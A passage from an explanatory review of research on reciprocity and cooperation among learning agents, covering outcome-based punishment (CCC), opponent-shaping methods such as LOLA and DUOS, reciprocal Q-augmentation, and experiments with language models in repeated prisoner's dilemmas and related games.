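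Like amTFT, CCC requires cooperative policies to be exchangeable, so that players who learned different ones can still cooperate. Driving policies are not exchangeable, because it works equally well for everyone to keep left or for everyone to keep right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into an oncoming driver who keeps right. Players in such a game have to coordinate as well as resist the temptation to defect, and CCC doesn't help them coordinate.

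The proof also requires that occasional defection against a cooperator be at least as profitable as steady cooperation. This condition can fail when a policy takes time to carry out. If cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching between the two may stay in the middle and earn nothing. One remedy is to use two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent follows each policy for longer.

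### Setting the threshold in a finite game

In a game of limited length, a cooperative partner can look like a defector by chance. The fish may be scarce, the starting position may be poor, or the partner may have learned a slightly different way of cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replace the fixed threshold with one that changes at every step and allows for such variation.

The agent first learns a cooperative and a selfish policy in the same way as an amTFT agent. During play it runs 32 simulated games between two cooperators and another 32 between a cooperator and a defector, and advances each by one step for every step of the real game. The threshold for the agent's total reward at step t is

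T(t) = (1 − α) × (the q-th percentile of the totals with a cooperative partner) + α × (the mean total with a defector).

In Fishery, q was 10% and α was 0.05. Suppose that at some point a tenth of the simulated cooperative games have totals of 125 points or less, and a cooperator facing a defector averages 28. The threshold is then 0.95 × 125 + 0.05 × 28, or about 120. An agent would defect with 118 points and cooperate with 122.

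Lowering q or raising α lowers the threshold. The agent then mistakes fewer cooperators for defectors, but it takes longer to notice a defector and lets a careful one gain more. The best threshold depends on how much the simulated games with a cooperative partner overlap with those with a defector. In Fishery, after a short time, most games with a cooperative partner stayed above the threshold and most games with a defector fell below it.

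A CCC agent can recover from a false alarm if its partner keeps cooperating, because the agent's reward rises while it defects. Recovery is less certain between two CCC agents, since one agent's false alarm lowers the other's reward and may cause the other to defect too.

### Results in Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme, then matched agents from different pairs in games of 1,000 steps. They used the same three measures as for amTFT.

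| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Selfish policy | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

The scores imply that when a selfish agent plays a cooperator, the selfish agent gets about 172 and the cooperator about 28. Two cooperators get 141 each and two selfish agents get 64 each, so Fishery is a prisoner's dilemma on average.

CCC worked well in this tournament. A partner gained 31 points by being selfish towards an unconditional cooperator, but lost 64 by being selfish towards a CCC agent. The CCC agent gave up only 3 points to a selfish partner. It scored 16 points less with a copy of itself than unconditional cooperators scored with each other, presumably because of false alarms. However, the tournament used fixed policies, and none was designed to take a few young fish while staying just above the threshold.

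Hidden actions also made cooperation harder to learn. An agent that has just eaten a young fish may see the same empty water as one that has just let it swim away, although the pair can expect more reward in the second case. Training methods that estimate the value of each situation failed to produce cooperative agents in Fishery, and Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect that this ambiguity was the reason. They instead used a method that adjusts the policy directly.

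### When harm arrives late

CCC can also be used where the partner's actions are visible, since it needs much less computation than amTFT. In Coins it did about as well as methods that look at actions. The comparison in Pong, where a player gains 1 point for scoring and the other loses 2, came out slightly in its favour:

| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
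| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Risky Pong | Cooperative policy | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |

In the risky version, a player who concedes a goal loses 2/p points with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer set p to 0.1, so the player loses 20 points for about one conceded goal in ten, and the average loss per goal is still 2. A contractor who skips safety checks creates a similar risk, because most jobs turn out fine but the occasional failure is very expensive.

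The change makes little difference to an amTFT agent, which estimates the expected value of each action, though it needs more simulations to estimate this accurately. A CCC agent cannot detect defection until it loses points. The chance that seven goals cause no loss is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Even an agent that retaliated after its first loss would concede ten goals on average before retaliating, and a selfish player scores only about twelve against a cooperator in a game of 1,000 steps.

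CCC therefore lost its main advantage. It still halved the damage compared with unconditional cooperation, but a partner now earned 5.7 points more by being selfish than by cooperating. amTFT still gave its partner a small incentive to cooperate, though two amTFT agents did worse together than in ordinary Pong.

The long-run guarantees still apply to risky Pong if the game is long enough. The partner must score 29 goals before the chance of seeing no harm falls below 5%, and at the same rate that would take well over 2,000 steps. The required length depends on how random the rewards are and how long the starting position keeps affecting the game, so a designer who knows neither can't tell whether CCC will react in time.

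### Judging by outcome or by intention

Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT intention-based because it evaluates a partner's action by its expected consequences at the time. They cite a dice experiment and note that people often give outcomes more weight than is optimal.

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave everything to the roller, another usually gave an even split, and the third usually gave everything to the other player. Any die could produce any of the three splits, so the choice of die showed what the roller wanted, while the roll determined how the money was divided. The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the roller's payoff at no personal cost.

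Outcomes affected responses more than intentions did. A selfish result made the response $4.29 harsher on average than a fair one, while choosing the selfish die rather than the fair one made it only $1.47 harsher. Of the 30 people responding, 11 considered only the outcome, 14 considered both outcome and intention, none considered only intention, and five gave the same response in every case.

Part of this was a dislike of unequal results. When the roller had no choice of die, people responded about $2.17 more harshly to a selfish result than to a fair one. But the difference was $2.12 larger when the roller had a choice, even after accounting for which die they chose. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents may be useful between people who will meet again, because it teaches the other person to be careful. It also protects against someone who only pretends to mean well.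 CCC offers similar protection, since a partner can't gain credit with moves that look cooperative but bring the agent nothing.

Neither reason applied in the experiment, which was anonymous and played once. When people play repeatedly and can see what their partner intended, most of them behave differently. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, reran the noisy repeated game of Fudenberg and colleagues but showed subjects intended as well as actual moves. More than two-thirds of subjects used strategies that ignored the actual move, and cooperation was as high as in games without errors.

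Ignoring accidents is also in players' self-interest when intentions are visible, because it lets them reach the highest equilibrium payoffs. With the less generous of the two sets of payoffs that Rand and colleagues used, constant defection was the only equilibrium if intentions were hidden, but cooperation was an equilibrium if they were visible. A minority of players still considered outcomes. When cooperation was less profitable, about 15% punished accidental defections, and when it was more profitable, about 19% forgave attempted defections that had accidentally failed.

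The two experiments suggest that judging a partner by outcomes is mainly a substitute for information about its intentions, and a poor one when luck plays a large part. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine both kinds of evidence. For instance, an agent could judge its partner by the partner's visible actions when it can predict their effects, and by its own rewards when it can't.

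### Later work with partial information

Outcome-based punishment can also emerge without anyone designing it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, let learning algorithms set output in a market like Green and Porter's, where firms see only the price. Given enough time, the algorithms learned to collude and to respond to low prices with price wars that were harshest at first and then faded. Like a CCC agent, they punished low prices whether cheating or weak demand had caused them.

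A CCC agent needs only its own reward during play, but its cooperative training also uses the partner's reward. More recent methods have mostly removed this requirement. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes an agent that never sees the partner's reward. It learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the partner's interests by applying its own Q-values as if it were in the partner's position. This requires the two players to have the same available actions and similar incentives. The agent must also see the full state and everything the partner does, so it couldn't replace CCC in Fishery. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, estimate others' rewards in a similar way, but their agents value those rewards as ends in themselves.

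Agents can struggle to learn to help each other when the help is hidden, even if none of them is tempted to defect. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a task in which two agents share one key and each earns a reward for opening its own door. Both earn a larger reward if both doors are opened, so the first agent should drop the key after using it, but the second can't tell whether anyone has done so. Every learning algorithm they first tried achieved the joint reward less often than random play. Simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust their policies directly, improved once they could see their own previous action, but several more elaborate methods still failed. The task isn't a social dilemma, because an agent loses nothing by dropping the key, so selfishness may not explain some failures of cooperation under partial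 observation.

Less information can even lead to better outcomes. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021), two learners face either a prisoner's dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability. They learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma if they can tell which game they are in, but if both are sufficiently unsure, an outcome that is more rewarding for both becomes stable. This is probably because they must choose one policy for both games, and cooperation can be rewarding in the Stag Hunt. The uncertainty is about the game, not the partner's conduct, so it doesn't make defectors easier to detect.

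In a larger population, an agent can also learn about a partner from that partner's dealings with others. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* that learning agents could sustain cooperation even when only one outsider observed each game. Unlike the two agents in Fishery, these agents could also choose whom to play with, so they could avoid a known defector instead of staying and retaliating.

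## Selfish learning agents that come to reciprocate

amTFT and CCC agents follow a built-in rule for reciprocating. Researchers have also looked for learning methods that lead agents to reciprocate without such a rule, simply because reciprocating raises their own reward.

### Why naive learners defect

An agent needs some memory of its partner's behaviour to reciprocate, but memory isn't enough. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that all their Q-learning agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. The agents had more difficulty against another learner, which kept changing its behaviour and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents with longer memories and longer periods of exploration did best.

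Naive learners move toward defection from the start of training. Suppose that two agents each cooperate with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after the partner defects, with p and q both starting at 1/2. Neither agent responds to the other yet, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round on average and defecting earns 3. Both agents therefore lower p and q. Once they defect nearly all the time, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to cooperate again. Each could have made cooperation worthwhile for the other by raising p, but a naive learner does not account for this benefit because it treats its partner's policy as fixed.

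Naive learners sometimes learn to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, under broad conditions, Q-learners in self-play learn win-stay, lose-shift. Those conditions presumably exclude the usual payoffs, with which any agent that discounts the future does better to defect against win-stay, lose-shift. Large populations of gradient learners can also reach generous tit-for-tat if their learning rates vary. But pairs of learners that follow the gradient of their own reward usually defect.

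### Anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its policy will affect what its partner learns next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma these can be the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy, plus one for the first round. Let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected discounted rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where

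Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

is the next step of a naive partner with learning rate η. The symbol ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ₂. If the step is small, the LOLA agent changes its policy in proportion to

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

A naive learner would use only ∇₁V₁. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ is how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much the agent's policy alters the partner's next step. The term therefore moves the agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn in ways that benefit the agent.

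For example, suppose that a patient agent starts with p and q at 1/2, and that its partner cooperates at random in half of all rounds and learns only how often to do so. With the usual payoffs, the two parts of the gradient are:

| Probability of cooperating | Naive part | Added part |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperation (p) | −0.75 | +10.5η |
| After defection (q) | −0.75 | −14η |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities equally. A LOLA agent lowers q even faster, but it raises p if η is above 1/14. It moves towards tit-for-tat because the partner will then learn to cooperate more often.

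Foerster and colleagues compared the methods in 50 training runs with δ = 0.96. Each agent lost 1 point per round under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Naive learners paired with each other lost an average of 1.98 points per round, while LOLA agents paired with each other lost 1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, the paired LOLA agents lost slightly more, 1.17 points per round.

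A selfish owner would also prefer LOLA. These are the average payoffs to the agent on the left:

| | vs naive learner | vs LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more against either partner. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA, but it got −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA itself. They acknowledge that an adversary might find better ways to exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradients allow.

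In Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. These LOLA agents had access to their partner's policy parameters. When they had to infer the policy from the partner's moves, the share fell to about 60%.

### The assumption of a naive partner

A LOLA agent computes its partner's next step, so it must know or estimate the partner's policy and payoffs. It also assumes the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption makes LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent. When two LOLA agents play each other, each expects to shape the other's learning without adapting in turn, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. LOLA can also lead agents away from stable solutions they had already reached.

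Later methods address these faults separately. COLA searches for a pair of update rules that are consistent with each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping as a combination of LOLA and a more cautious method with strong convergence guarantees. But if each LOLA agent is wrong about the other, it is puzzling that two of them cooperate.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They studied learning-aware agents that remember many games with the same partner, during which the partner may update its policy. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over all these games, so it has a reason to influence what the partner learns. It doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns.

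These agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they had started out always defecting. They used policies like Press and Dyson's, which make cooperation worthwhile for the partner but give the extortioner the larger share.

When two agents that had already learned to extort trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner's partner earns more by cooperating more, even if the partner is also an extortioner. If neither gives way, both get little more than the payoff for mutual defection. Each agent therefore gets the other to cooperate, but neither gains the advantage it sought.

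In a mixed population, naive learners make it profitable to abandon constant defection for extortion, and other learning-aware agents push extortioners towards cooperation. Without naive learners, the learning-aware agents never got out of mutual defection. Their partners' policies didn't visibly change from one game to the next, so they couldn't discover that reciprocating would make a partner more cooperative.

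This also explains why LOLA works and when it fails. A LOLA agent can look ahead by more than one of its partner's updates. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the partner it imagines is still similar to the LOLA agent it faces, so it learns both to extort and to give way. If it looks many steps ahead, it is in effect planning for a naive learner, so it learns only to extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and did badly when they looked many steps ahead. To check that the agents with longer look-ahead had not simply learned to defect, they matched a policy trained with 20 steps against a new naive learner, and the policy extorted it.

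On this account, cooperation between sophisticated agents depends on their also having partners they can exploit. A designer can add naive learners to a training population, but outside the laboratory, the owner of a naive learner would have a reason to replace it because it gets the smaller share.

A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of games played in parallel, so in a batch of 100, an action in one game has only about a hundredth of the effect on the update that it would have if that game were played alone. Meulemans and colleagues add up these small effects across the batch instead of averaging them, so that the incentive to influence the partner doesn't disappear. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current game, and when they trained the same neural networks with it, the whole group ended up defecting.

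They tested their algorithm in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which a player can zap the other to freeze it for a while. Agents trained only with naive partners got those partners to do most of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less.

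### Working out the partner during the game

In these experiments, naive learners changed their policies between games. A sequence model, the kind of neural network behind language models, can also adapt within a game by responding to what has happened so far, without changing its weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether this fast adaptation could replace naive learners.

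Weis and colleagues trained sequence models on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a player with a random memory-one strategy. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard learning algorithm and with a new one that the researchers designed.

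Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when the agents trained only against each other, and also when they still met the random players but were told at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to work out how the partner plays, so it doesn't learn to adapt during the game. Its partner then has little to gain by influencing it.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of this explanation separately. An agent trained only against random players learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, the researchers trained two agents that had learned to extort against each other. The two agents became more cooperative during each game,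 and further training made them even more cooperative.

The design is simpler than earlier ones because every agent both adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, and has weights that change slowly in ways that exploit its partners' adaptation. The random players are also easier to supply than naive learners because they only have to be varied.

The evidence so far comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every game also lasted 100 rounds, so an agent that could count them would gain by defecting in the last one, and cooperation might then unravel. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable network might not behave that way.

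### Discovering an update rule

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find the learning rule itself. In their method, DUOS, one neural network contains the agent's policy, and another updates that policy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen. The second network's weights stay fixed after training, while the policy restarts from random behaviour with every new partner.

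In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, DUOS played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner. Both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had evidently made its partner cooperative by changing its policy over time.

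Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds by the end, but their training had partly rewarded cooperation directly. DUOS trained against its own copies 40% of the time, and in those matches Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. The result is therefore weaker evidence about selfish agents than DUOS's exploitation of naive learners, where DUOS was credited only with its own payoff.

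In a tournament against other learning methods, DUOS had the highest average score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Tit-for-tat had won Axelrod's tournaments in the same way. Training against naive learners alone seems to produce agents that do badly against agents like themselves. M-FOS and SHAPER, which were trained this way, scored poorly against their own copies in Chicken, a game in which both players do worst when neither gives way.

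DUOS was less successful in Coins, where it came third of five. Its update rule there could only weaken or reverse an ordinary learning step, and it ended up leaving the step almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues found no sign that DUOS influenced its partners' learning.

### Imitating how helpful others are

All of these methods influence a partner's learning over many games. Eccles and colleagues took a more direct approach. They gave some agents, called imitators, an added reward for reciprocating and left the others, called innovators, purely selfish.

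An imitator learns to estimate the niceness of an action, which is how much the action raises or lowers the reward that another player can expect. It does this by observing how the innovator's actions affect its own later rewards. It then applies the same estimates to its own actions, with the positions reversed, which requires the players to have the same actions and similar payoffs. Its added reward is

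−(own niceness − innovator's niceness)²,

where each player's niceness is a total that gives less weight to older actions. The imitator loses reward by being either less helpful or more helpful than the innovator. Forgetting older actions makes it forgiving.

In Coins, the imitators' estimates were sensible, averaging −0.35 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost 0 for taking one's own. The method also worked in groups of five, with one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator regularly went to clear waste from the river and several imitators followed, after which everyone had more apples to pick. In Harvest, the group nearly exhausted the apples early in training but then learned to pick them more sustainably.

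The innovator had a selfish reason to lead these efforts, because four others copied whatever it did. This avoids the usual problem with reciprocity in groups, which is that one player's conduct has little effect on how the others behave. When Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean and kept training it among copies of itself, contributions fell quickly.

Agents that imitated only the innovator's choice of actions did no better than selfish ones. An imitator has to respond within the game to the innovator's behavior, because otherwise the innovator never experiences the consequences.

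Selfish agents can learn to cooperate with reciprocators, as the innovators do. The imitators are not selfish, because their added reward gives them a preference for reciprocity, much like the fairness preferences that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents.

### Two policies from one set of Q-values

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* presents reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA). Like amTFT, RQA has an agent switch between two policies, but it does not use the partner's rewards.

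Let Q(a, b) be the reward the agent expects when it chooses a and the partner chooses b. The agent also predicts the partner's response to a, written here as b̂. It estimates the partner's reward as Q(b̂, a), which is what the agent itself would expect if the two changed places. It then trains two policies to maximise these values:

cooperative value = Q(a, b) + wQ(b̂, a)

hostile value = Q(a, b) − wQ(b̂, a)

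The weight w determines how much the partner's estimated reward counts. With w = 1, and the usual payoffs in place of longer-term rewards, the values are:

| Partner's move | Agent's move | Cooperative value | Hostile value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

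The cooperative policy cooperates even with a defector, because the defector's 5 points count as a benefit. This makes the policy easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, an agent that used only this policy averaged 0.7 points per round, while its opponent, the standard learning algorithm PPO, averaged 3.7.

To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total G of how much its partner's moves have cost it:

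G = max(0, previous G + expected value − actual value).

The expected value is what the agent would have received from a cooperative partner, and the actual value is what it received from the partner's move. When G passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets G to 0 and cooperates again. Because G can't fall below 0, a partner can't build up credit by cooperating for a long time, as it can with a CCC agent. The rule measures the agent's loss, whereas amTFT measures the partner's gain.

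Two PPO learners defected against each other, for a joint payoff of 2 points per round. When one of them played a switching RQA agent, the joint payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. The result was the same whether the RQA agent had learned its policies beforehand or was still learning them during play. The selfish learner learned to cooperate because it earned more that way, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with a Teacher and a Learner.

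The method was less reliable in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by naming a slightly lower one than the other player. Two PPO learners earned a joint payoff of 14 out of 20. Pairing a PPO learner with the RQA agent raised this to 19.3 if the RQA agent had trained in advance, but only to 16.8 if both learned at the same time.

### Where prosocial rewards do better

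In CleanUp-Lite, the unconditional version of RQA, which always cooperated, did better than the switching version. The total reward was 18 when a PPO learner played with the unconditional agent, 16 when it played with the switching agent and 14 when it played with another PPO learner. The results varied by up to 5 points in either direction over five runs, so the ranking of the two RQA agents is uncertain, but there is a plausible reason for it.

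The switching agent punished its partner mainly by zapping it, and it tried to do so about twice as often as the unconditional agent did. A frozen partner can't clean the river, so zapping also leaves fewer apples for the punisher. The threat had some effect, since the PPO learner cleaned about 18% more waste than it did with the unconditional agent, but this apparently didn't make up for the disruption.

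Defection is also hard to identify in CleanUp-Lite. The best arrangement may be for one player to clean while the other picks apples, so a player that only picks apples could be doing its share or taking advantage of the other. A reciprocator that treats this player as a defector may break up a useful division of labour.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar advantage for prosocial rewards in Stag Hunts. Suppose two players who hunt together get 2 each, anyone who forages gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 75% confident that the other will hunt too. A player that gives equal weight to both players' payoffs needs to be only 37.5% confident, because it counts foraging while the other hunts as a bad outcome. The prosocial player is therefore more likely to start hunting, and its partner can then learn that hunting is safe.

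Reciprocity helps less in this situation because hunting together is already an equilibrium of a single round. The players need confidence in each other more than they need a threat of retaliation.

A threat can still help a learner that has settled on the safe option. In the RQA experiments, a PPO learner playing a repeated Stag Hunt reached a joint payoff of about 6.7 out of 8 with an unconditional RQA agent and almost 8 with a switching agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared prosocial agents only with selfish ones, so their results don't show that prosocial rewards work better than reciprocity in every Stag Hunt.

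The benefit of prosocial rewards also depended on how many players had to coordinate. Making one player prosocial greatly improved a five-player group's chances of hunting together when the other four were connected only through that player, but had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In a game where everyone's success depended on whichever of the five players worked least, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

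Even in a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent depends on its partner's ability to learn. If the partner keeps foraging whatever the agent does, the agent hunts alone and would have earned more by being selfish.

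## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

The learning agents in most earlier experiments had to discover reciprocity by trial and error. Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, and can play a new game from a written description. Researchers have therefore tested whether they reciprocate when told to pursue their own interests, and whether they respond to incentives as the theory of repeated games assumes.

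### Playing from a prompt

In a typical test, the model gets a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the moves in earlier rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points. It replies with a move, often after writing out its reasoning. A program then adds both players' moves to the history and sends the next prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can reciprocate only by responding to the history in the prompt.

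A model that copies its partner may have worked out that copying raises its payoff, or it may be following well-known advice about the game. Researchers usually try to make the game harder to recognise. For example, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, left out the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves A and B, but a capable model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. A better test changes something that should affect a selfish player's choices, such as the chance of another round, or something that shouldn't, such as the units of the payoffs.

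Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in an Axelrod-style tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did as well as the best of these strategies and sometimes better, and they adapted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy during a game. But their training data may have included descriptions of many of these opponents, so we can't tell from their scores how they chose their moves.

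### The same partner or a new one

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and they played in every possible combination. In the repeated games, the probability of another round was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. These are the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates:

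| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record visible | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with the records of the partner's earlier partners too | 0.23 |

In single-round games, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so agreeableness alone doesn't explain the cooperation in repeated games.

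Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to models that scored better, much as programs' shares of the population grew or shrank in Axelrod's ecological rerun. The average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition but fell to 0.02 in single rounds. The rise came from models that did badly with the others losing their share of the population, not from any model learning.

In theory, patient players can also sustain cooperation with changing partners if they can see enough of each other's records. The models, however, cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. Information about whom the partner had played before lowered cooperation further, although it should help a model distinguish justified retaliation from unprovoked defection.

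Written judgements of other players may support cooperation better than bare records of their actions. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which a donor can give up c points so that a recipient gains b, and the same two players never meet again. If nobody else learns what the donor did, a selfish donor should never give. GPT-4o Mini nevertheless gave 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never did. If everyone can see what donors do, giving can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b. Letting recipients broadcast comments about donors consistently increased cooperation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better than chat models at giving only when they could gain from it.

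Smaller models may not cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing partners, as people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people in an earlier experiment. People cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 29% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and two other models cooperated more when partners changed. This is weak evidence about selfish play, because the prompt told the models they were humans with a limited ability to work out the best strategy.

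### Whether the models weigh the future

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability, δ, between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the visible history between two and four rounds. Neither change had much effect on cooperation with a fixed partner.

This could mean that the models don't weigh the future at all, but a selfish player might respond the same way. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. A player choosing between grim trigger and always-defect should cooperate if it thinks its partner uses grim trigger with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 43% at δ = 0.7, 25% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. A player fairly confident in its partner would therefore cooperate in all three cases. A stricter test would set δ below 1/2, where a selfish player should defect whatever it believes. The length of the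 history needn't matter either, since tit-for-tat uses only the last round.

The results with changing partners are harder to reconcile with the theory. Agents in these games cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though they then had less reason to protect their reputations.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, made a change that should have had no effect. They multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best reply to any strategy the same, just as it makes no difference whether a price is in pounds or pence. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, in five languages. These are each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales:

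| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Other models changed their behavior less, and some changed it in the opposite direction. A player that only compared expected totals would not change its behavior in either direction.

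Besides the payoffs, the prompts described a criminal interrogation and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when told that they were selfish, so it is risky to assume that a model given this instruction is pursuing its own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues found that models most often justified their moves by their own payoff and by equilibrium reasoning, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its move.

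### Ten rounds with a known end

When both players know which round is the last, backward induction tells two selfish players to defect throughout. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in such games, mostly lasting ten rounds. The main example was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation rates across the social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three models illustrate the main patterns:

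| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 71.5% | 56% | 1.5% |
| Round 1 | 99–100% | 87% | under 3% |
| Round 10 | 57% | 0% | under 3% |
| After the partner cooperated | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| After the partner defected | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is closest to selfish reciprocity. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in every round. GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected, which is the strategy backward induction leads to, but this earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat. A model that assumes its partner will also use backward induction loses many points if the partner doesn't.

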